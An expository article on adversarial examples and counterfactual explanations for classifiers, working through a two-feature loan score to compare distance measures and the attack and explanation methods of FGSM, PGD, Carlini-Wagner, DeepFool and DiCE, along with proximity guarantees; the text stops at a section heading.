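# Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations: size of the change, guarantees of nearness, and stability

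## Classifiers, decision boundaries and the size of a change

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email as spam or not spam, a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object, or a loan application as approved or refused. Most modern classifiers learn their rule from data, and the rule is often too large for anyone to read. Researchers can probe it by looking for a small change to a single input that alters its class. In computer security, they do this to expose the classifier's errors, and they call the slightly altered inputs that it gets wrong adversarial examples. Researchers in explainable machine learning want to tell a person what a decision depended on, so they look for counterfactual explanations, which are altered inputs as close as possible to the original that would have received a different decision. The mathematics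 is largely the same in both cases, and a loan decision with two features is enough to show most of it.

### A score and a threshold

Suppose a bank records an applicant's annual income a and savings b, both in tens of thousands of pounds, and computes the score f(x) = 3a + 4b − 10 for the applicant x = (a, b). The bank approves a loan if the score is zero or more. An applicant with an income of £10,000 and savings of £5,000 is the point (1, 0.5), which scores 3 + 2 − 10 = −5, so the bank refuses.

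A classifier can in general be written as a scoring function followed by a second function that turns the score into a label (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021, *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*). The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label switches. For the bank, it is the line 3a + 4b = 10. The bank refuses applicants below the line and approves those on or above it. An image classifier with many classes computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score, so its boundaries lie where the top two scores tie.

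The gradient of a score is the list of rates at which the score rises with each feature. Here the gradient is (3, 4), because another £10,000 of income adds 3 points and another £10,000 of savings adds 4. The gradient points in the direction of the score's fastest increase, at right angles to the boundary. Because the bank's score is linear, the gradient is the same for every applicant, and a short formula gives the nearest approved point.

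### One problem with two origins

Both communities start from the same problem. Given an input x, find the x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to the classifier placing x′ in a different class from x.

Here d is a distance, a rule that assigns a size, called the distortion, to any change. When there are more than two classes, the condition may require x′ to be assigned to a particular class. An altered input is valid if it receives the desired decision, and the valid input closest to the original is the nearest counterfactual.

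Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues posed the problem for images in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They had expected a network that recognises objects well to tolerate tiny changes to a picture, since such changes do not turn one object into another. They took an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping every pixel in range. Finding the exact minimum was too hard, so they approximated it. They still succeeded on every sample and every network they tried, usually with changes that a person could hardly see. On AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 per pixel. Random noise did far less damage than these purpose-built changes. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits barely readable but still left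 about half of them correctly classified, while purpose-built changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues called the altered images "adversarial examples" and took them as evidence of blind spots in the networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that linear classifiers have the same weakness.

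Counterfactual explanations came out of a debate among European lawyers over whether the General Data Protection Regulation gave people a right to have automated decisions explained. Explaining a network with millions of internal values to a layperson seemed almost impossible. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling the person which facts would have had to differ, without explaining the network's internals. In their example, an applicant is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. They wanted such a statement to help the person understand the decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since taken a similar approach in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), where a telephone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month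 contract based on an automated credit check. The court held that it could be appropriate to tell such a person how far a variation in their data would have changed the result.

Wachter and colleagues immediately saw that their work overlapped with the security literature. They cited DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) built to find the smallest change that alters an image's class, and called what it looks for "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk and colleagues showed that, with suitable settings, DeepFool and the method of Wachter and colleagues return the same point on a linear score.

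Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples still have different uses. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) imagines a loan applicant who learns that she would have been approved with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. She might also discover that she would have been approved if she had declared two pets she does not own. Whether the two kinds of altered input differ in nature or only in use is still disputed.

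### Four ways to measure a change

The shared problem is incomplete until someone chooses d. Four distances dominate the literature. For a change that adds v₁ to the first feature, v₂ to the second and so on:

- L0 counts the features that change at all.
- L1, or Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute changes: |v₁| + |v₂| + …
- L2, or Euclidean distance, is the straight-line length: √(v₁² + v₂² + …).
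- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest single change: max(|v₁|, |v₂|, …).

L1, L2 and L∞ are p-norms, (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + …)^(1/p), with p equal to 1, equal to 2, and growing without limit, respectively. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change doesn't double the number of nonzero entries.

Research on attacks and research on counterfactuals tend to use different distance measures. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found that L0, L2 and L∞ were widely used for attacks on images. In work on counterfactuals, L1 is the most explored choice, according to the review *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Much of the difference comes from the kind of data involved. Carlini and Wagner could make a large image network err by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Such a change may affect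 every pixel, which makes it very large in L0, but it is tiny in L∞ and invisible to the eye. A loan applicant, however, has no use for advice to change every entry on the form slightly, so L1 is a better fit because it tends to produce changes to only a few features.

The answer for the refused applicant at (1, 0.5) depends on which distance is used. The score has to rise by 5 points, and the distances differ in how many points a change of one unit can add.

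Under L1, raising income by one unit adds 3 points and raising savings by one unit adds 4, so the smallest change raises only savings. The distance is 5/4 = 1.25 and the nearest point is (1, 1.75).

L∞ distance counts only the largest change, so once one feature has moved, moving the other by the same amount adds no distance. Raising both together increases the score by 3 + 4 = 7 per unit. The distance to the boundary is therefore 5/7, about 0.714, and the nearest point on it is about (1.714, 1.214).

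Under L2, the best direction is that of the gradient, which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so each unit moved in that direction raises the score by 5 points. The distance to the boundary is exactly 1, and the nearest point on it is (1.6, 1.3). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the general formula for the change as −f(x)·w / ‖w‖₂², where w is the list of weights. For the bank, this gives 5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (0.6, 0.8). This change reaches the boundary exactly, which is enough for a bank that approves at zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed to cross the boundary, so they lengthened the final change by 2 per cent.

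L0 counts the features that change, so it hardly distinguishes between the options here. Changing one feature is enough to change the classification, and setting savings to 1.75, setting savings to 17.5, and setting income to 2.667 with savings unchanged are all changes of size one.

The table measures each candidate by all four distances, with the smallest value in each column in bold.

| Altered applicant (income, savings) | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
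|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.75): savings only | **1** | **1.25** | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| (1.6, 1.3): along the gradient | 2 | 1.4 | **1** | 0.8 |
| (1.714, 1.214): both equally | 2 | 1.429 | 1.010 | **0.714** |
| (2.667, 0.5): income only | **1** | 1.667 | 1.667 | 1.667 |

In pounds, the L1 change is £12,500 more in savings, and the L2 change is £6,000 more in income and £8,000 more in savings. Each gives the nearest approved applicant under its own distance, and someone has to choose the distance because the classifier doesn't specify one.

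The units of measurement matter as much as the formula. Suppose the bank records savings in thousands of pounds and leaves income in tens of thousands. The applicant becomes (1, 5) and the score becomes 3a + 0.4b − 10, which gives every person the same result as before. But one unit of income now adds 3 points to the score and one unit of savings adds only 0.4, so the nearest point under L1 changes income alone. The advice switches from saving more to earning more, although only the unit for savings has changed.

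Wachter and colleagues dealt with this by dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a value in the data and the feature's median. The units cancel, and a given change adds less to the distance if the feature varies widely across the population. They tested several distances on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, undergraduate grade average and entrance-exam score. For the same network and one student, they compared the changes each distance gave for lowering the prediction to the mean. The student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and a prediction well above the mean. With race restricted to its two recorded values, plain squared L2 gave an exam score of 45.9 and an impossible grade average of −1.6. Scaling by each feature's standard deviation gave a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score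 of 33.1. The L1 distance weighted by median absolute deviation left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered only the exam score, to 32.4.

The practical effect of the choice of distance depends on what is being compared. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, reports that the choice significantly affects results. *NICE* (2021), which introduced a counterfactual algorithm and compared it with others, found correlations above 0.9 between differently scaled L1 and L2 scores and concluded that its choice of distance had made little difference. These findings can both be right, because a different distance may barely change a ranking of algorithms over many cases but completely change the advice to one applicant.

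No distance on the list clearly matches what people care about. Carlini and Wagner noted that no distance measure perfectly tracks human perception of images. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues had 167 participants rate 85 counterfactual explanations. Across all 85, the ratings had only a negligible correlation (below 0.1 in size) with the number of changed features and with the L1 distance. People did prefer fewer and smaller changes in explanations about whether a mushroom is edible, but no clear pattern appeared for heart disease. The study had only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, so it could reliably detect only large effects and may have missed a moderate link. The difficulty is older than machine learning. Wachter and colleagues took the idea of a "closest possible world" from the philosopher David Lewis,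 who, as Freiesleben recounts, conceded that similarity between worlds was the weak spot of his theory.

### When the boundary bends

Everything so far assumed a straight boundary, but neural networks have bent ones. In a ReLU network, a very common type, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Gaines and Bi (2026) explain in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that these units divide the input space into flat-sided regions. The network is linear within each region, so its gradient is constant there and changes at the borders, where a unit switches on or off.

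Even with a single unit, following the gradient can miss the nearest approved point. Suppose the bank counts savings above £10,000 at half weight, so that the score becomes 3a + 4b − 10 − 2·max(0, b − 1). The boundary is now two straight pieces that meet at (2, 1). The refused applicant still scores −5 and the gradient there is still (3, 4), but following it to (1.6, 1.3), the nearest approved point in L2 under the old rule, gives a score of −0.6 and another refusal. The nearest approved point is now about (1.92, 1.12) in L2, at distance 1.11, and the corner in L1, at distance 1.5. Confirming either answer requires checking both pieces of the boundary. That is easy with one unit, but Gaines and Bi note that the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of input features, and that mapping them all is intractable for most networks.

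Methods for real networks therefore have to be judged on control of distortion, proximity guarantees and stability, as well as on whether they find an input with a different class. Control of distortion is how a method keeps the change small, either by penalising distance or by forbidding any change beyond a fixed limit. A proximity guarantee is a proof that no input of another class is closer than the one the method returned, up to a stated tolerance. It comes from the algorithm used, regardless of which community devised it. Stability is the degree to which an explanation still holds when the applicant's details differ slightly or the bank retrains its model. It is usually taken for granted in counterfactual advice. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* that such advice is based on the assumption that the same classifier will be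 in place when the applicant comes back.

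## How each family of methods keeps the change small

A method can keep the change small in three ways. A budget method fixes a maximum distance in advance and searches within it for an input that the classifier puts in a different class. A penalty method sets no limit and adds the distance to the quantity it minimises. A linearisation method treats the classifier as linear near the current input, computes the shortest step to that linear boundary, and repeats. Adversarial attacks use all three, while gradient-based counterfactual methods mostly use penalties. The refused applicant at (1, 0.5), who is 5 points short on the score 3a + 4b − 10, is a good test case because the distance to the nearest approved point is already known to be 5/7 (about 0.714) in L∞ and 1 in L2.

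### Budgets

Budget attacks usually work through a loss, a number that is low when the classifier confidently gives a stated label and high when it does not. The attacker takes the input's current label and looks for the change that raises its loss the most. The fast gradient sign method, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

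Here ε is the budget, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" replaces each nonzero entry of the gradient with +1 or −1. Every feature with a nonzero slope therefore moves by the full ε, because a budget measured in L∞ lets each feature move by up to ε regardless of how far the others move. If the loss had constant slopes g₁, g₂, …, a change δ would raise it by g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …, which is greatest when each feature moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

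For the bank, the loss for the label "refused" rises with the score, so both features go up. With ε = 1 the applicant moves to (2, 1.5), scores 2 and gets the loan, but the change is 40 per cent larger than the 0.714 needed. With ε = 0.5 the applicant moves to (1.5, 1), scores −1.5 and is still refused. Because the score is linear, no other change within ε could have raised it further, so the failure at 0.5 proves that no point within that distance would be approved. If the boundary were curved, the same failure would not rule out an approved point within that distance.

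Carlini and Wagner stress that the method's inventors designed it to be fast rather than to produce minimal changes. It does reliably cause errors. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports an error rate of 99.9 per cent for a simple linear classifier and 89.4 per cent for a neural network, which gave its wrong labels an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. These figures measure how often the classifier fails at one fixed distance, not how much less change would have been enough for any particular digit.

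Projected gradient descent spends the same budget in several smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, projection means clipping each feature to within ε of its original value. The method recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can follow a bend that a single step would miss.

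Suppose the search starts from the refused applicant with ε = 1 and α = 0.4. The first step leads to (1.4, 0.9), which scores −2.2. The second leads to (1.8, 1.3), which scores 0.6, so the loan is approved at a distance of 0.8. The third would lead to (2.2, 1.7), which is outside the budget, so clipping moves it back to (2, 1.5). Unless it is stopped early, the search continues past the approved point to a more distant one, because each step is chosen to raise the loss and distance within the budget is not penalized.

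This suited Mądry and colleagues, who wanted to train networks that make no errors within a given distance of the training images and so needed to find the worst error within that distance. When they ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around single images, the final losses were all very similar, but the end points were about as far apart as random points within the allowed distance. A classifier can therefore have many equally damaging errors within that distance, and the method is not designed to return the closest.

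A budget can use other distances. Carlini and Wagner describe an earlier attack with an L0 budget, which changes the most influential pixels a few at a time and stops when the label changes or when it has altered more than a set number of pixels. A researcher can use any budget method to estimate distance by lowering the budget until the attack fails. For the bank, lowering ε in the sign step to 5/7 gives the nearest approved point in L∞. The estimate is rougher on real networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the smallest ε at which the fast gradient sign method fooled the classifier on 90 per cent of images, because on some datasets it never reached 100 per cent, however large ε was.

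### Penalties

The counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues minimises a sum of two terms. One is the squared gap between the score and a target score, and the other is the distance from the original input. A weight sets the balance between them. Pawelczyk and colleagues write the sum with the weight λ on the distance:

(f(x′) − s)² + λ · d(x, x′)

where s is the target score. With squared L2 distance and a linear score, the minimum has an exact formula. Let w be the list of weights, ‖w‖² its squared length, and m the score still missing. Moving at right angles to w adds distance without adding score, so the best change must be some multiple t of w. It raises the score by t‖w‖² and has squared length t²‖w‖², which leaves a single number to choose:

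minimise (t‖w‖² − m)² + λt²‖w‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives t = m / (λ + ‖w‖²), so the change is

δ = m · w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

For the bank, m = 5, w = (3, 4) and ‖w‖² = 25. At λ = 25 the change is 5 × (3, 4) / 50 = (0.3, 0.4), which is half the distance to the boundary. It moves the applicant to (1.3, 0.9), where the score is −2.5 and the bank still refuses. At λ = 1 the score is about −0.19, also a refusal. No positive λ is small enough to produce an approval, because the score rises by only m‖w‖² / (λ + ‖w‖²), which is always less than m. Near the target the squared gap is almost flat, so moving the last bit of the way would reduce it by less than the distance penalty would grow.

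One remedy is to aim slightly past the boundary. With a target of 0.5 and λ = 1, the applicant ends at about (1.63, 1.35), scores 0.29 and gets the loan at an L2 distance of 1.06, which is 6 per cent more than necessary. Another remedy, used by Wachter and colleagues, is to keep adjusting the weight until the remaining gap is small enough to ignore. In their test on diabetes data, they aimed for a risk score of 0.5, and the counterfactuals they printed scored 0.51. With either remedy, the user has to check the final decision, because an altered input can have a low sum and still be invalid.

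Pawelczyk and colleagues state this formula correctly in matrix form, but a later simplification in their appendix drops a factor of 1/λ. From the faulty version they derive an "optimal" weight of ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1), at which the method supposedly reaches the target exactly. For the bank, that weight is 25/24, and the correct formula then gives a score of −0.2. The method reaches the boundary only in the limit as λ shrinks to zero, so it matches DeepFool on a linear score only in that limit.

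The attack of Carlini and Wagner avoids the shortfall by using a different loss. For a target class t it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(0, highest score of any other class − score of t)

The loss falls linearly as the target class's score approaches the other class's, and it is zero once the scores are equal. If the bank's two classes have scores f and −f, the loss is max(0, −2f), and Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the minimum lies at δ = c · w. At c = 0.1 the applicant again stops halfway. At c = 0.2 the applicant reaches (1.6, 1.3), exactly on the boundary, and a larger c does not move the minimum further because the loss is already zero. A finite weight is therefore enough to reach the boundary, which is never true with the squared gap.

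Finding the weight c requires a separate search. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks, describes minimising the sum for one value of c, checking whether the loss has reached zero, and using binary search to find the smallest c that works, abandoning the search if c exceeds an upper limit. Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. On digits, a c below 0.1 rarely changed the label, while a c above 1 always did but with more distortion than necessary. They explain that when the weight is large, the first steps reduce the loss as fast as possible without regard to distance.

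Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on 1,000 random instances and found that the quality of the results varied by a factor of three between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss and the one earlier attacks had mostly used, did badly. Its average gradient was about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the altered one, so a weight on the loss large enough to start the search was far too large by the end. Carlini and Wagner also added an optional margin to their own loss, which makes the attack continue past the boundary until the wrong label's score leads by a chosen amount. A user who sets this margin chooses a larger change than is needed to switch the label.

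Mothilal, Sharma and Tan extended the penalty approach to several answers at once. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, reasoned that one nearest answer may be useless to a particular applicant, who might do better with a choice. Their method, DiCE, looks for k altered inputs c₁, …, cₖ together and minimises

average loss + λ₁ · average distance to x − λ₂ · det(K)

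The last term rewards diversity. K is a table with one row and one column for each altered input, and its entry for the pair (cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 / (1 + the distance between them). For two altered inputs, the determinant of K is 1 minus the square of their shared entry. If the two are identical, this is 1 − 1² = 0. For the bank, the savings-only answer (1, 1.75) and the income-only answer (2.667, 0.5) are 2.917 apart in L1 distance. The determinant is then 1 − (1/3.917)² ≈ 0.93, so suggesting both earns almost the full diversity reward.

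DiCE uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the classifier favours the desired class by a fixed margin. Mothilal and colleagues chose it because a loss that measures the gap to full confidence keeps rewarding change after the decision has switched, which pushes features to extreme values. They tested DiCE with up to ten suggestions per person on four datasets about income, credit and bail, using λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. Nearly all its suggestions were valid and distinct, while methods without a diversity term increasingly returned duplicates or failures as the number of suggestions grew. However, DiCE's suggestions were further from the original than those of the methods that optimised for closeness alone.

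These papers differ in which term the weight multiplies, so their weights can't be compared directly. Wachter and colleagues and Carlini and Wagner multiply the loss, so a larger weight favors a new decision and allows more change. Pawelczyk and colleagues and Mothilal and colleagues multiply the distance, so a larger weight keeps the result closer to the original. Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, also put λ on the distance, in a general formula that they say covers most counterfactual methods. A λ of 25 on the distance corresponds to a λ of 0.04 on the loss. Confusing the two can make a search fail. Pawelczyk and colleagues put λ on the distance but keep the original instruction to increase it until the score reaches the target, so each increase moves the result further from the target.

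### Linearisation

DeepFool, the attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, has neither a budget nor a weight to tune. For two classes it repeats three steps:

1. Compute the score f and its gradient ∇f at the current point.
2. Treat the score as linear and take the shortest step to where it would be zero, which is −f · ∇f / ‖∇f‖².
3. Stop if the class has changed, and otherwise go back to step 1.

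The bank's score is linear, so DeepFool reaches the boundary in one step, at (1.6, 1.3). It may need more steps when the boundary bends. If the bank counts savings above £10,000 at half weight, the same first step falls short, with a score of −0.6. The gradient there is (3, 2), and a second step leads to about (1.74, 1.39), where the score is zero. The total change has length 1.16, about 4 per cent longer than the 1.11 needed to reach the nearest approved point. It is longer because the first step followed the gradient at the starting point, which differs from the gradient where that step ended.

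When there are more than two classes, DeepFool computes the distance to the linearised boundary with each rival class and steps towards the closest boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give versions for other distances. The L∞ version moves every feature by |f| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + …) in the direction that brings the score closer to the boundary. In the bank example, each feature moves by 5/7, which reaches the nearest boundary point in L∞. The direction is the same as in the fast gradient sign method, but the length is calculated from the score, so it doesn't have to be guessed in advance.

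The table compares the three approaches on the original linear bank. For the squared penalty, λ is on the distance.

| Method and setting | Altered applicant | Score | L2 | L∞ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 0.5 | (1.5, 1) | −1.5 | 0.707 | 0.5 | refused |
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 1 | (2, 1.5) | 2 | 1.414 | 1 | approved |
| Squared penalty, λ = 25 | (1.3, 0.9) | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | refused |
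| Squared penalty, λ = 1 | (1.577, 1.269) | −0.19 | 0.962 | 0.769 | refused |
| Squared penalty, λ = 1, target 0.5 | (1.635, 1.346) | 0.29 | 1.058 | 0.846 | approved |
| Carlini-Wagner, c = 0.2 | (1.6, 1.3) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | approved |
| DeepFool, L2 | (1.6, 1.3) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | approved |
| DeepFool, L∞ | (1.714, 1.214) | 0 | 1.010 | 0.714 | approved |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on real image networks, measuring the L2 length of each change as a fraction of the image's length. DeepFool's average change was about a fifth of that of the fast gradient sign method, and at most a tenth on large photographs. DeepFool also needed slightly less change than the original penalty attack of Szegedy and colleagues and was much faster, taking 0.11 seconds for a digit against more than 4. Part of its advantage over the fast gradient sign method comes from measuring changes in L2, the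 distance DeepFool minimises, whereas the sign step is optimal for a linear approximation under L∞.

### What counterfactual methods add to the distance

An attacker can usually use a standard distance on pixels, which all have the same unit and range. A loan application may contain an income, an age, a job type and a country of origin, so counterfactual methods need extra steps to compare changes across these different kinds of features.

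The first addition, which Mothilal and colleagues take from Wachter and colleagues, is to divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of its spread. This scaling can reverse the advice. Suppose the median absolute deviation is £20,000 for income and £5,000 for savings. Raising savings alone by £12,500 is then a change of 2.5 deviations, while raising income alone by £16,667 is a change of only 0.83. The applicant is therefore advised to earn more under the scaled distance, but to save more under the plain L1 distance. The advice now depends on how other people's incomes and savings vary, which is only a rough guide to what this applicant would find easy. The scaling also fails if more than half the applicants share the same value for a feature, such as zero previous defaults, because the median absolute deviation is then zero and the formula divides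 by it.

Sparsity, or changing few features, is a separate goal from closeness. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) includes minimal change in its definition of a counterfactual example and describes sparsity as an additional property that is often desired. An L1 distance encourages sparse answers but leaves small unneeded changes when the search stops early. After the search, DiCE therefore resets slightly changed features to their original values, one at a time, as long as the decision holds. If a search returned (1.05, 1.8) for the bank's applicant, with a score of 0.35, DiCE could reset income to 1. The score would fall to 0.2, which keeps the decision, and the applicant would need to change only one feature.

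Counting changed features treats them all as unrelated. Kuriabov and colleagues argue that this produces small edits that make no sense together. For each pair of features, their penalty multiplies a weight by two numbers, one for each feature, that are close to 1 if the feature has changed and 0 if it has not. A pair therefore adds to the penalty only when both features have changed. The weight is low for strongly correlated features, such as income and credit limit, and high for unrelated ones. In images it can be low for neighbouring pixels, which favours changing one compact patch over scattered dots.

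Categories are harder, because there is no natural distance between two occupations. Mothilal and colleagues count any change of category as 1 and no change as 0. They considered using how common each category is, but rejected it because frequency is a poor measure of difficulty. A new degree is hard to get however many people have one. Their own rule has a similar weakness, since it counts a new degree the same as any other change of category. A gradient search also needs continuous values, so DiCE gives each category of a feature a number between 0 and 1, penalises numbers that do not add up to 1, and picks the category with the largest at the end. In Wachter and colleagues' law-school data, race had the value 0 or 1, and an unrestricted search proposed values such as 0.9 and −0.4. They then fixed race at each permitted value in turn and kept the closer result. Attacks on images have a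 milder version of the problem, because a stored image allows only whole brightness levels. Carlini and Wagner rounded their results to those levels and, where rounding weakened the attack, adjusted pixels one at a time.

Some features cannot change, or can change only within limits. DiCE accepts a list of features that may vary and a permitted range for each. These restrictions can make the change larger. If the refused applicant cannot hold more than £10,000 in savings, the nearest approved point in L2 moves from (1.6, 1.3) to (2, 1), and the distance rises from 1 to 1.12. If savings cannot change at all, the distance is 1.67.

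Researchers disagree about which features to lock. Verma and colleagues hold that a recommendation should never change an immutable feature such as race, since nobody can act on it. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual which changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race. In one of DiCE's results on bail data, the defendant would have got bail if they had been Caucasian. Mothilal and colleagues accept that the defendant can't act on such a result, but value it for raising questions about bias in the model. Locking the feature gives better advice but hides this evidence, so whether to lock it depends on whether the person receiving the explanation wants to reapply or to contest the decision.

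Verma and colleagues start with the loss and the distance, restrict the search to features that can change, then add a term for sparsity and another for closeness to the training data, which favours plausible results. The method minimises the total. By design, even a perfect search can therefore return a sparser or more typical counterfactual instead of the one nearest to the original input.

### Changes too small to see and changes meant to be read

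The two families also have different reasons for keeping the change small. An attacker wants an observer to miss it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that a classifier should ignore changes smaller than the precision of the data. For images that store 256 brightness levels per pixel, as many do, that means any change smaller than one level. Attacks succeed anyway because tiny changes add up across features. A sign step raises a linear score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With ε = 0.01, the bank's score rises by 0.07 points. If the bank used 1,000 features with the same average absolute weight, the same ε would raise the score by 35 points without noticeably changing any single feature.

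Such a change would be useless as loan advice. Wachter and colleagues complained that none of the standard work on attacks used appropriate distances, since most of it favoured small changes to many variables. Their objection is fair if the aim is to explain a decision, but it does not make those distances wrong for testing security. Kuriabov and colleagues also contrast noise-like changes that are hard to detect with coherent changes that show how a decision could differ.

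The methods differ in purpose, but this contrast has exceptions. Kuriabov and colleagues describe a clinical case in which a change smaller than the precision of a measuring instrument would alter the predicted label. Such a change is as hard to notice as an adversarial one, but a doctor could learn from it that the prediction is unstable or that the instrument needs to be more precise.

### Within a budget, small on average, smallest possible

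Papers describe their results as "small" or "minimal" in three senses that need different evidence.

"Within a budget" means the altered input lies no further away than a stated limit. Anyone can check this by measuring the distance and running the classifier. If a search succeeds, the nearest input of another class is at most that far away, which is why Carlini and Wagner describe attacks as giving an upper bound on a network's robustness. A failed search gives no lower bound, except in simple cases such as the linear bank.

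"Small on average" describes a method's results over many inputs, usually compared with other methods, and can hide large errors in single cases. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, compared the Carlini-Wagner attack with true minimum distances, which they computed with an exact solver for a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. Under L∞, the average distortion was 0.042 for the attack and 0.038 for the proven minimum, and the minimum was smaller by an average of about 12 per cent per case. In many cases, though, it was 30 or 40 per cent smaller than the best result from an iterative attack. The averages cover only the 38 cases out of 90 in which the solver finished, so they may not represent the harder ones. An average error of 12 per cent may be good enough for comparing the robustness of two networks, but a larger error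 in a single case would matter to a person who was told to save £12,500 more when about £8,000 would have been enough.

Showing that a change is the smallest possible requires a proof that no input closer than the one returned changes the decision. For a linear score, a short formula provides this proof, but a network generally requires an exact solver. Papers often describe weaker results in the same terms. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define an adversarial perturbation as the minimal one, then state that DeepFool is not guaranteed to find it. Pawelczyk and colleagues list the fast gradient sign method among those that find the minimum change, although it was never meant to do so. Carlini and Wagner report that using the smallest successful c gives a solution "within 5% of optimal 70% of the time", but by "optimal" they mean the result of their own search with the best value of c, and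 that search could have missed a closer image.

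## Whether adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations are the same thing

On the bank's linear score, the DeepFool attack moves the refused applicant to (1.6, 1.3). The penalty method of Wachter and colleagues, a tool for explanation, approaches the same point as its distance penalty shrinks to zero. Some researchers hold that the two families produce the same kind of mathematical object under two names. Others hold that an adversarial example must have some further property that a counterfactual can lack, such as a wrong label.

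The answer matters when an engineer measures a classifier's robustness by the distance to the nearest counterfactual, because the engineer is assuming that a change of decision at that distance is an error. That is true for a photograph with invisible noise, but not for an applicant who is £500 short of a sensible threshold. Freiesleben warns against measuring robustness this way on tabular data, where each input is a row of named features.

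### One calculation, two kinds of features

Wachter and colleagues made a narrower claim than their phrase about "a different name" suggests. They equated DeepFool's goal with finding the closest possible world only if the distance measure is suitable. They objected to the distances that most attacks use, and noted that adversarial images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that whether a counterfactual comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is. They said counterfactuals will not reliably explain image classifiers until researchers can characterise natural images better.

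Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, treat adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations as fully equivalent. They write both tasks as the same constrained minimisation and argue that using a different distance does not make it a different kind of method. They call the resulting puzzle "the explanatory divide", which is why the same calculation produces a helpful sentence about a loan but a baffling change to a picture.

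They don't think distance explains the difference between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations. If attacks were uninformative only because they change too many variables, an attack that changed one variable should be informative. Su, Vargas and Sakurai built an attack that alters a single pixel, and in most cases this produced at least one wrong label. The change is sparse and visible, but it explains nothing about how the classifier recognises objects.

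Browne and Swift also reject the appeal to possible worlds. Attackers have printed adversarial images, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled the classifier, so such images can exist. This only partly answers the objection, because an image can exist and still be very unlike the classifier's training data. Browne and Swift concede that noise with such specific properties is unlikely to arise by chance.

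Their own explanation is that the features differ in meaning. A loan applicant understands income, and a patient understands body-mass index, but nobody learns much from the redness of one pixel. For image classifiers, they suggest stating counterfactuals in terms of units inside the network. In their invented example, a network labels a picture "building" when a unit that usually responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32, and would have labelled it "car" if the activation had been 0.87. This is difficult because many units have no single meaning, such as one researchers found that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

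Freiesleben objects that if the meaning of the features were the only difference between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations, researchers who attack tabular classifiers would simply use counterfactual methods. Instead, they develop their own. Ballet and colleagues, for example, ask experts which features are irrelevant to a decision and concentrate their changes on those features. Other researchers have produced apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images without using any high-level concepts. The separate methods for tabular data show only that researchers treat the two things differently. But they do expose a gap in Browne and Swift's account, because the meaning of the features determines whether a person can understand a change, not whether the new decision is a mistake.

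### Freiesleben's definitions

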